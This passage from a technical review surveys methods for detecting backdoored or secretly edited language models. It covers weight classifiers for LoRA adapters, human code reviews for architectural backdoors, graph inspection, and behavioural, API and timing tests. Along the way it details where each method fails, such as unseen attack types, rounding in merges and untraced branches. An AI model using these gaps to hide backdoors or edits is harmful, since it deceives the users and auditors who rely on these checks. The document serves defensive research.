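The base model named for an adapter is also not always the right one. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked a random sample of 80 public LoRAs for a matching base model and a change large enough to matter. Only 7.5% passed. Of those that loaded, 66% had a base-model mismatch. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 was trained on Llama 3, and another was so weak that it had no real effect. A model with an adapter can therefore give wrong answers simply because the adapter and base model don't match.

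### Classifying adapters from their weights

Several groups have trained classifiers to find backdoored adapters without running the model. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues built the largest collection, PADBench, which has 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Their detector, PEFTGuard, multiplies out $BA$ for the query and value matrices in every block and feeds the results to a small neural network. For Llama 2 7B, that turns a file of a few megabytes into more than a billion numbers. PEFTGuard was between 98% and 100% accurate on the types of adapter in its training data. It was also at least 99% accurate on several LoRA variants that were not in that data.

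PEFTGuard was much worse at detecting kinds of backdoor it had not been trained on. After training on one kind, it often did no better than chance on another, with accuracy as low as 50%. Training on three kinds and averaging several networks raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90% and 95%. *Customization under Fire* (2026) likewise found that, on adapters that alter image generators, PEFTGuard generalized poorly to targets outside its training set.

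*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 statistics from the attention matrices of one block, such as how much of the weight change lies along a single direction. A trigger with one fixed response should produce a more concentrated change than ordinary training. The detector classified all 100 held-out adapters correctly in each of three model families, but it needs new labeled adapters for every family. The test adapters also came from the same procedures as the training set, which makes them easier to classify than an adapter from an unknown source.

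*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to PEFTGuard. It computes similar statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention part, and tests all three detectors on PADBench. The table gives AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Test adapters | PEFTGuard | 20-statistic detector | Z-PEFT |
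|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training, own tests | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unseen attack, average in the Z-PEFT comparison | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| AdaLoRA, when absent from training | 0.00 | not tested | 0.26 |

The comparison on unseen attacks makes Z-PEFT look somewhat better than it should. Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training, while the averaged version that Sun and colleagues tested on the same four attacks reached a mean AUC of 0.96. The second detector had only five statistics in the retest instead of 20.

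The failures on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, are more serious. An AUC of 0.00 means that PEFTGuard rated every clean AdaLoRA adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. When the training set included AdaLoRA, both PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT separated the two groups perfectly. A user with an unfamiliar kind of adapter cannot tell which of these situations applies.

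Detection can also depend on model size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a single weight statistic that perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC fell to 0.65 because random initialization affected the statistic more than the backdoor did.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms on a site as large as Hugging Face. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean adapters, a scan of 200,000 adapters would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

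### Could these detectors find a factual edit?

None of these papers tested factual edits, and there is good reason to doubt that the detectors would find them. The adapters in PADBench change only query and value matrices, but MELO and ELDER change feed-forward matrices. Z-PEFT and the main version of PEFTGuard would have no input from such an adapter. Leaving out feed-forward matrices may also matter for detecting backdoors. When Lelle replaced activations in parts of a backdoored model, the feed-forward down matrices in the middle and later blocks had the strongest influence on the backdoor, and the value matrices had little.

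The number of edits would also affect detection. An adapter trained on one new fact is like a backdoor in that both link a narrow set of prompts to a fixed answer. It might well produce the same concentrated change, so a detector could flag it. Training on a thousand facts with different answers would probably spread the change over many directions. The adapter might then look more like one from ordinary question-and-answer training, which detectors are trained to classify as clean.

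Other results suggest that adapter weights contain information about what was trained into them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of each change in one attention matrix and converted it into token scores. Their backdoors made the model write "HACKED". A token like this ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but was usually missing from the top 20 at 1%. The same calculation on a late layer's down matrix might show the new answer of a strong factual edit, though this is untested.

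*W2T* (2026) predicts attributes of an adapter's training data from its weights. One of its collections has a separate adapter for each of many short texts, which is close to having an adapter trained on a single fact. But a broad attribute such as the emotion in a text is much easier to predict than the name of a new prime minister.

An analyst who already has an adapter can more simply compare the model's answers with and without it, as with Transformer-Patcher's neurons. An ordinary adapter usually changes the exact probabilities on every prompt, so a small change on a question about one fact isn't evidence that the fact was edited.

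### Merged adapters

A publisher can remove the separate file by adding the adapter to the base weights:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The merged checkpoint has the same architecture, tensor names and shapes as the base model, so the edit is visible only when the weight values are compared. In the Llama 2 7B example, 64 matrices would differ from the base, and each difference would have a rank of at most 8, apart from rounding. An analyst can factor each difference into two thin matrices whose product has the same effect as the original $A$ and $B$, though their individual values may not match.

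Rounding can disrupt this pattern. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding less than half that gap to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that lost much of the adapter's effect to rounding when the adapter was merged. The merged model matched neither the base model nor the model with the adapter attached. A factual edit could weaken or disappear in the same way while still leaving scattered differences in the weights.

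In 4-bit formats with shared scales, merging an adapter can leave each weight's stored code unchanged. The method in *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) changes only the scales, so an analyst who compared only the codes would conclude that the model was unchanged.

MELO and ELDER choose a different addition for each prompt, so merging them in this way would lose their routing. A merged release is therefore more likely to contain one or more ordinary adapters. Merged language models are often more popular than their parents, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, so changed weights are no more suspicious in themselves than an adapter file. Merging can also make a model worse. When Aharon and colleagues added four adapters that had passed their audit to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its score on a set of math problems fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

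If several adapters have been merged into a release, a tensor diff shows only their sum, and the analyst generally can't separate them from the weights alone. If the publisher names the adapters, the analyst can merge the same ones into a trusted base model, using the same software and number format, and compare the result with the release. Any matrix that still differs contains a change the named adapters don't explain.

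## Can reviewers find routing logic in model code?

A release that uses GRACE or WISE usually includes its router in custom Python files, which run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Anyone can read those files, but when two studies asked people to look for added logic in model code, most of them missed it. Both studies used architectural backdoors rather than knowledge edits, but these backdoors work enough like an editor's router for the results to be useful.

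### Architectural backdoors and editors' routers

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "architectural backdoor" for hidden behavior that comes from a model's structure rather than its trained weights. A trigger in the input activates the behavior, as with other backdoors, but it can survive retraining every weight from scratch.

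Like a router, an architectural backdoor tests each input and changes the computation only when the test succeeds. Ordinary quality checks therefore tend to miss both. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues added backdoors to a trained image classifier in nine configurations (*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, 2024). In eight of them, accuracy on normal images stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 92.96%.

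A knowledge edit and a backdoor differ mainly in intent and disclosure. Someone who uses GRACE to correct an outdated fact can describe the edit on the model card and leave the name `GRACEAdapter` in the code, where a text search will find it, while someone who plants a backdoor hopes that nobody finds it. If a publisher keeps an edit secret, it is hard to tell from a backdoor, because a reviewer can work out from the code what a router does but not why someone put it there.

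### Fourteen reviewers and two vision-language models

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on the code of two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. They prepared a clean and an altered version of each model's main code file. The alteration made up about 1–1.5% of the file, or roughly 19 lines for Qwen3-VL.

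The 14 participants were ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. The study had two phases:

1. Participants had 15 minutes to examine all four files in a standard code editor, choose the version of each model they preferred and explain why. Nobody had told them that a file might contain a backdoor.
2. The researchers then warned them that one might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes to mark suspicious lines.

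| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the altered file | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Raised a security concern before the warning | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Found the mechanism after the warning | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The preferences don't show that people like altered code. If all 14 participants had chosen by tossing a coin, ten or more would have picked the altered file about 9% of the time. They cited coding style, how the file imported other code, how modular it seemed and what features it appeared to add. The last reason suggests that some noticed extra code in one version and counted it as an advantage.

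The result after the warning is more striking, though 14 people are too few for a reliable detection rate. If one practitioner in ten could find the BLIP backdoor, there would still be about a 23% chance that nobody in a group of 14 would find it. Briglia and colleagues therefore present the study as qualitative evidence. Most participants were also students, and professional code auditors might do better.

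The time limit made the task harder, because five minutes for four files is 75 seconds each, which is not enough to read 1,200 lines. But the task was easier than a real review in that participants received only the relevant files and didn't have to find them in a repository or among its dependencies.

Participants had both the altered code and the original, but nobody had told them which was which. Briglia and colleagues don't report whether anyone ran a program to compare the two. For Qwen3-VL, doing so would have left only about 19 lines to check. The study therefore gives evidence about how well people spot a backdoor by reading, but little about how well they would do with a list of the differences.

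The altered models keep the backdoor's numbers in the state dict, so an ordinary save should write them to the checkpoint as extra tensors. An analyst with the full release could also find these tensors by comparing tensor names, without reviewing any code.

### The earlier study of image classifiers

The 2026 study followed the method of Langford and colleagues, who recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part, participants compared pairs of models, with one minute to read each. In the second, they knew a backdoor might be present and had two minutes to examine each file.

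| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 14 |
| Altered models | six image classifiers | two vision-language models |
| Time after the warning | two minutes per file | five minutes for four files |
| Clean version of the same file | not provided | provided, but not identified as clean |
| Altered version preferred | 12 of 36 choices | 18 of 28 choices |
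| Backdoor found after the warning | 11 of 30 reviews | 1 of 28 reviews |

The preference figures are not comparable because each pair in the earlier study had two different networks, so a choice could reflect which network a participant knew. All ten people who compared two clean networks, MobileNetV3 and ViT, chose ViT.

Langford and colleagues give the detection rate as 37% in one place and as 10 of 55 in another. Their counts for the individual networks add up to 11 detections in 30 reviews of altered files, which matches the 37%. The other 25 reviews were of clean files, where there was nothing to find.

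Detection rates varied widely between files. Participants found the backdoor in four of five reviews of EfficientNetV2 but in only one of eight reviews of GoogLeNet, so the average over the six networks is a poor guide to the rate for another network. Participants were also unsure of about half of their correct answers.

False alarms were also common. In 10 of the 25 reviews of clean files, participants marked harmless code as suspicious. Across the study, they most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights from a link, and next most often code that rescales an image using fixed numbers, though neither was a backdoor. If a reviewer reading a file alone says a line looks odd, that is weak evidence that the line was added.

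The participants in this study were students and researchers from one department, so the 37% is not an estimate of what a professional audit would achieve. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) incorrectly describes them as professional reviewers.

### Why comparing code is easier than reading it

A reviewer with a single file has to judge whether each line belongs there. That requires knowing what normal model code looks like, and much of it looks strange, with unexplained constants, special cases for old versions, and operations the reviewer may never have seen.

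A diff, which lists the lines that differ between two files, removes most of this work. It omits lines that match the trusted file, so it won't show the rescaling step that worried participants in the 2024 study if the original code includes it. The reviewer can then ask why a copy of this model needs each remaining line.

Suppose a release is labeled Llama 2 7B and includes a modified copy of the standard code. The diff might show a new class that stores keys and values, and one changed line in the feed-forward layer to call that class. The reviewer can see that the original model has no such step, even without recognizing it as GRACE.

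A reviewer can find the changed lines without understanding them. The participants who liked the altered files for their apparent extra features may have noticed the added code and taken it for an improvement. Reviewers should therefore treat any new operation as unexplained until its purpose is clear, even if the code looks well written. Neither study measured how often people succeed when they have a labeled original and a diff, so the expectation that they would do much better is based on the task being smaller.

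The comparison also depends on having the right original. Model code changes between versions of the Transformers library, and a diff against the wrong version can contain hundreds of harmless changes. The analyst can compare the release with several versions and start from the closest match. Running the same formatter on both files removes differences in spacing and line breaks. If the publisher has renamed variables or reorganized the file, the diff may be so long that the analyst has to review the code as if there were no original. A new architecture has no original to compare with.

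If the release is a copy of a well-known model, the analyst can often avoid the problem by loading the release's weights into the standard code, which disables any router that exists only in the custom files.

Language models can also review code. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six altered files to two chatbots. With simple prompts, Google's Bard identified the backdoor in about half of them, while GPT-3.5 found almost none. Bard also flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer. Both systems are now far out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model would find, especially one given the diff as well as the file.

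### Inspecting the computation graph

A computation graph, which records a model's operations in a format such as ONNX, can reveal additions that a reviewer reading only one file would miss, such as a router imported from another file. Childress and colleagues also describe attacks in which the source code is clean and a compromised export tool adds the hidden part later, so only the exported graph would show it.

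In their survey, Childress and colleagues recommend comparing the exported graph with a reference copy of the intended architecture. GRACE should appear as a distance calculation and a choice between two outputs, and WISE as a second matrix product and a comparison with a threshold. They give no detection rate, but say the method takes little effort and is good at finding obvious additions, though it is likely to miss logic that someone has spread through the network or obscured.

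Even without a reference, reviewers can compare a model's blocks with one another. In Llama 2 7B, for example, all 32 blocks perform the same operations, so a distance calculation in block 27 alone would stand out. This comparison would not help against an editor that changes every block in the same way.

Some export tools build a model's graph by recording only the operations that run on one example input. When an `if` statement controls the edit and the example doesn't trigger it, the graph may omit the edited branch. A graph that matches the reference is therefore stronger evidence against an edit if the tool records both branches or the analyst examines the exact graph that users will run.

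Programs that display a model's graph can also omit routing logic. Langford and colleagues warn that torchviz, which draws the graphs of PyTorch models, shows only the parts that have parameters. A distance test might not appear. They advise checking the final graph after all automatic optimization, but note that harmless graphs can look suspicious. In their example, part of the graph of an unaltered YOLOv5, a model that finds objects in images, closely resembles a backdoor.

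Researchers have also proposed rules that need no reference graph. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output, and searching for components whose outputs always stay within fixed limits. They report no detection rate for either. Langford and colleagues suggest concentrating on code that handles the raw input, the output or another representation that an attacker can interpret without knowing the weights.

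These rules suit backdoors that have to survive retraining, but they could easily miss a knowledge editor. An editor's author has the trained weights and can put a router in any layer without connecting it directly to the input text.

Another rule from Langford and colleagues may work better. It flags several consecutive operations without learned weights, unless the combination is known to be harmless. The rule could flag GRACE's distance test, but it would not flag the equivalent router made from a matrix, a bias and a ReLU.

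Servers often process requests from several users together, in a batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, developed an automatic check that traces how data can move through the graph and formally proves that one user's request can't affect another user's answer. On Hugging Face, the check found more than 200 models without this separation, all because of an unintended side effect of how they compress numbers. Childress and colleagues put the count at 269 of the 1,680 models scanned.

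The guarantee covers only this property, so a router that uses only the current user's prompt would pass even if it changed the answer to a factual question.

### Other defenses and their measured results

Childress and colleagues describe several further defenses. Few of these defenses have measured results for architectural backdoors, because most public test collections contain models with altered weights or training data.

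| Defense | Measured result in the survey | Likely use against an editor's router |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for inputs that cause sudden changes in output | near-perfect accuracy for one tool, DeBackdoor, which searches for triggers such as shapes and patches | limited, since the search has to reach an edited prompt |
| Training a classifier on the responses of clean and backdoored models | effective on conventional image classifiers, with no figure for architectural backdoors | unknown |
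| Formal proof that no input close to a normal one activates a hidden branch | works up to about 10 million parameters | impractical, since Llama 2 7B is about 700 times larger |
| Monitoring outputs while the model is in use | no figure for architectural backdoors | only when someone triggers the edit |
| Signed, reproducible builds | no detection rate | shows that the release matches its source code, which still needs review |

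Automated scans of public models have produced many warnings but little confirmation. According to Childress and colleagues, the Guardian scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of all kinds, not only architectural ones, in 51,700 models. One flagged file, `SoccerTwos.onnx`, appeared to contain an architectural backdoor, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger it.

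Because their reviewers did poorly, Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors the model as it runs. It measures how much the hidden state changes from each layer to the next, learns the usual pattern from clean inputs, and flags inputs that deviate from it. On BLIP, it caught 92.4% of inputs that activated the backdoor and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 backdoor test inputs, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

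The detector also identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases on Qwen3-VL, which would give a code reviewer a specific input to trace through the program. But it can detect the hidden logic only when an input activates it. The researchers already knew their triggers, while an analyst looking for an unknown edit would first have to find a prompt that activates it.

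## Detecting edits from behaviour and hidden states

Detectors for edited facts in language models have a similar limit to the runtime detector for BLIP and Qwen3-VL. Many check for changes in the base weights, so they can't find an edit stored in an added module. Others check the model's answers or hidden states, which an added module changes only on prompts that trigger the edit.

### Methods that read changed weights

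*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes two methods that work from an edited value matrix without the prompt or the original matrix. The first trains part of the model to produce the new answer from the edited matrix, and was up to 99% accurate on ROME edits but less than 3% on AlphaEdit edits. The second removes the matrix's strongest components, which restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases on GPT2-XL and 63% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither method would work on a base matrix that the editor left unchanged, because that matrix doesn't contain the edit.

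Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, subtract a weight matrix before editing from the same matrix after editing. The directions in the difference reveal the edited subjects, and on batches of 10 to 100 edits the method identified at least 93% of these subjects from a list of candidates. It takes the rank of the difference as the number of edits, so it would count none if the base weights were unchanged.

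In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on many of the same positions in a weight matrix. A mask that set 5–15% of an edited layer's weights to zero, at the same positions for every edit, made the model prefer the original answer again for 68–82% of edits not used in training. On an unedited matrix, the mask would only delete weights that the base model uses.

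An analyst who has found a side memory could try these methods on it. They might not work, because the subtraction method relies on the formulas that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to compute their changes, while WISE trains its copy step by step through random masks.

### An experiment that includes GRACE

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on GRACE and on two editors that change weights: FT-M, which fine-tunes one feed-forward layer, and UnKE, which rewrites the weights of one transformer block. Given data from an edited model's response to a question, each classifier has to assign the question to one of six classes: an updated fact, misinformation, offensive content, bias, harmful advice, or no edit.

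The dataset has 1,157 questions with an edit and 275 without. Li and colleagues put all the edits into each of four models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 2 13B Chat, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and GPT2-XL. They trained the classifiers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

Five of the classifiers are standard methods applied to the last-layer hidden state at the question's last token. One is logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight for each class. The other three are for models available only through an online service. They process the question and answer with BERT, and two of them also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, either as summary statistics or as a sequence processed by a small LSTM network. Li and colleagues simulated a closed model by giving these three only the output of the same four open models.

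The table lists F1 scores on GRACE for seven of the eight classifiers. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of questions assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of questions belonging to the class that the classifier found). Random guessing would score about 0.16.

| Classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
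| Hidden state, linear layer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Hidden state, small neural network | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Hidden state, AdaBoost | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Text and probability statistics | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Text and probability sequence | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The eighth, linear discriminant analysis, scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

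GRACE was about as easy to classify as the other two editors. Logistic regression averaged 0.81 on GRACE, 0.82 on FT-M and 0.83 on UnKE. The text classifier with the probability sequence averaged 0.79 on GRACE, 0.83 on FT-M and 0.79 on UnKE.

### Does the classifier detect the edit or the topic?

These scores don't show that the classifiers can tell whether a model has been edited. Every model in the main tests had edits, and the six classes differ in subject matter. Questions about tax fraud are easy to tell apart from questions about the office a nineteenth-century politician held, in any model. Most of the unedited questions also came from a different dataset than the edited ones, so a classifier could separate them by style.

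Several of the results fit this explanation. UnKE's edits almost completely failed on two models. Llama 2 13B gave the new answer to 1.2% of the questions before editing and 2.1% after, and GPT2-XL stayed at 1.4%. Logistic regression still scored 0.82 and 0.81 on these models. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces that a classifier can use. That is possible for UnKE because it changes weights whether or not the answer changes.

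That explanation is much less likely for GRACE. When Li and colleagues rephrased the questions, GRACE's new answers appeared only 3–4% of the time, so most of the questions probably missed every key. A question that misses every key produces exactly the same hidden state as in the base model, so that state contains no trace of an edit. Logistic regression nevertheless scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on the rephrased questions, about the same as on the originals.

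Li and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on models without any edits, where the right label is always "no edit". Both classifiers they tried, when trained on GRACE, fell to an F1 between 0.03 and 0.07. These scores are hard to interpret because F1 appears to average over six classes, only one of which is ever correct here. Undoing that average suggests that the classifiers labelled 11% to 28% of the questions correctly and called the rest edited. A classifier that sorted questions purely by topic and style would produce a similar result, because it would give each question the same label as before, and about 19% of the questions in the dataset have the label "no edit".

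False alarms are common even on edited models. Averaged over the editors and models, the text classifier given the probability sequence labeled about 31 of about 83 unedited test questions (37%) as edited. Without the probabilities, it mislabeled about 24.

Changing the editor between training and testing makes the scores less predictable. When Li and colleagues trained logistic regression on FT-M and tested it on GRACE, F1 ranged from 0.17 to 0.42. Training on UnKE gave 0.48 to 0.82. The 0.82 came from Llama 2 13B, where nearly all of UnKE's edits had failed, so the classifier can have learned little about successful edits.

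The study is therefore better evidence for sorting known edits by type than for finding unknown ones. Sorting could still help an analyst who has confirmed many edits and wants to review the harmful ones first, although reading the new answers would often be enough.

Li and colleagues say that someone with the original weights can easily compare them with a model's current weights to find out whether it has been edited. This works for FT-M and UnKE but can miss edits made with GRACE.

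### A study with the missing control

Researchers can rule out topic as the explanation by training and testing the same classifier on the same questions in an unedited model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025). Their classifier has the simpler task of deciding whether a model's answer to a factual question comes from its original training or from an edit.

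Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with four editors, using 1,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact for each. ROME and MEMIT compute their weight changes directly, while MEND and MALMEN train an extra network to predict them. The team kept only edits that also worked on a paraphrase, and took the classifier's features from the paraphrase instead of the edited prompt. These features were the last token's final hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The training set had only 126 facts, half of them edited.

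| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| MEMIT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| MALMEN | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| None (control) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier did no better than chance on the unedited models, so its higher scores on the edited models must come from the edits and not from the questions. ROME's edits are the easiest to find, probably because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer.

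The classifier, trained on the two original models, also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. On the instruction-tuned GPT2-XL with ROME and zsRE, F1 was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on the original. An analyst can therefore train the classifier on edits made to a public base model, then use it to check a fine-tuned release that has no published list of edits. Training on one dataset and testing on the other also usually worked, but MALMEN's score on CounterFact fell to 0.26 on GPT-J and 0.07 on GPT2-XL.

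None of the four editors tested in *Has this Fact been Edited?* adds a module. The paper excludes SERAC, GRACE and MELO because anyone can undo their edits by removing the added module. But an analyst has to know the module is there before removing it, so a test that reveals its effects would be useful.

The classifier might well work on edits stored in an added module when a prompt triggers them. GRACE and WISE train their edits to produce a particular answer, which could cause the same excess confidence that makes ROME edits detectable. But the test design would be poorly suited to GRACE, because few GRACE edits on a model such as Llama 2 7B work on a paraphrase, so few would remain for testing. The study also assumes that the analyst knows which editor was used, and it does not show whether a classifier can tell that a model has been edited at all.

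### Finding a prompt that triggers the edit

Both kinds of classifier work on one question at a time, so the analyst has to supply the right question. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* calls it "highly impractical" to assume that the analyst has a list of possibly edited facts. The problem is worse with an added module, because a module with a strict router has no effect until its edit applies. ROME and MEMIT change a matrix that the model uses for every prompt, so their edits can also affect other questions about the edited subject.

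Editors differ in how closely a question must match a stored edit to trigger it, and GRACE is the strictest. *PRISM Edit* (2026) found that memory-based editors such as GRACE and WISE did worse on paraphrases than on direct questions, and attributed their behavior on new inputs to how well those inputs match the stored entries.

A long list of candidate questions would also produce many false alarms. If only three of 10,000 candidates are edited, a classifier that wrongly flags 37% of unedited questions would return about 3,700 of them. An analyst who has a copy of the base model can detect edits more reliably by asking both models the same questions and comparing the results.

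### Comparing answers with the base model

Sun and colleagues measured how well this works for editors that change weights. They put each of 2,000 subjects into the sentence "The mother tongue of … is" and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. They then picked the subjects with the largest differences, as many as there were edits. The table gives the share of edited subjects they found on CounterFact, with their weight-based method in the last row for comparison.

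| Method, editor and model | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comparison, MEMIT, GPT-J | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Output comparison, MEMIT, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Output comparison, MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Output comparison, AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Weight difference, MEMIT, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

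The sentence about a mother tongue helps detect an edit even when the edit concerns something else, such as the subject's employer, because these editors' changes also affect answers to other questions about the subject. In larger batches of edits, the changes overlap, and it becomes harder to tell which subjects were edited.

Both effects should differ for an added module, though none of these studies tested this. A fixed sentence would probably miss most GRACE edits and many WISE edits, because it involves a different relation from the edited one. Prompts that don't trigger the edit should give exactly the same probabilities in both models, so any difference is worth investigating and the analyst doesn't have to rank small ones. The exceptions are ordinary LoRA adapters and smoothly activated neurons, which affect nearly every prompt.

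The analyst would have to combine many subjects with many relations. Sun and colleagues used a list of 1,000 sentence patterns to work out which question someone had edited once they knew the subject. They scored each pattern by how much more certain the model had become:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}} + 10^{-9}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure of one token. If editing lowers the entropy from 3 to 0.1, the score is 29. If it only falls to 2, the score is 0.5. On Llama 3 8B Instruct with 100 MEMIT edits, the correct pattern ranked among the top 20 for 94% of CounterFact edits and 76% of zsRE edits.

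This score uses only the models' outputs, so an analyst could also calculate it for a release with an added module. Combining 2,000 subjects with 1,000 patterns gives two million prompts, each needing one next-token prediction. Running them at 100 prompts a second would take under six hours per model. The search would still fail if the edited question or its wording were not on the list.

Once a prompt gives different results in the base model and the released checkpoint, the analyst can compare their hidden states to locate the editor's module. If both models run in the same software and number format, their hidden states should match before the edited layer and differ from there on. For example, if the first difference appears in the output of block 27, the analyst should inspect the code and tensors for that block.

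*API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which different inference software changed a model's outputs even though the weights and decoding settings were fixed. When comparing the two models, the analyst should therefore use the same hardware, software and batches of prompts for both, and turn off random sampling. Running the base model twice would also help check that its outputs are repeatable.

### Models behind an online service

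If the model runs on someone else's server, the analyst usually can't control these conditions and has to rely on statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. It collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If answers from different sources agree less often than answers from the same source, the analyst concludes that the models differ.

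With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical change, such as quantization or a watermark, 77.4% of the time. The test showed that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. It also detected fine-tuning on code from the model's answers to unrelated Wikipedia prompts, and did so more than half the time after 42 training steps.

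This sensitivity comes from full fine-tuning, which affects answers far outside the training data. A good editor is designed to avoid such side effects. If none of the 25 prompts triggers an added module, the edited and unedited models have the same distribution of answers, and the test would report a difference only at its false-alarm rate of 5%, however many answers the analyst collects.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test, which compares the average log probabilities of a single output token. It can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but like less sensitive tests, it works only on prompts for which the probabilities change.

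Differences in software can also cause false results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model on different services, even reputable ones. In the paper's experiments with smaller models, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization less than 20% of the time.

Another option is to check the answers that a service gives its ordinary users. *API-TAIL* takes one answer to each natural prompt and measures how likely it is under the claimed model, without generating reference answers. An edited answer would often be very unlikely under the base model. With enough traffic, users might trigger an edit that the analyst would never have thought to test for. However, *API-TAIL* looks for a substituted model across a whole batch of answers, so a single edited answer could easily go unnoticed.

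### Timing

Unlike the other tests, timing doesn't require a triggering prompt, because GRACE's search and WISE's second matrix product happen on every prompt. The delays already mentioned, from about 3% for WISE to 32% for GRACE on a small T5 model, come from papers that measured the overhead of editing. None of them tried to identify an edited model from its speed.

You can measure a small delay if conditions are stable. Suppose individual runs vary by 5% and the module adds 3%. With 50 runs of each model, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is about 1%, so a 3% delay would stand out. On a shared server, variation in load and network speed could easily hide it.

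Finding a delay doesn't show what caused it, because a different version of the attention code or a different number format can change the speed by more than 3%. If the release includes custom model code, the analyst can narrow down the cause by timing the same weights with the custom code and with the standard code. But comparing the two versions of the code directly gives a much clearer answer.

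Some additions slow a model too little to be detected by timing it. For example, adding 100 neurons to one feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B increases the total computation in the model's feed-forward layers by about 0.03%. The changed tensor shapes would be far easier to detect than the delay.
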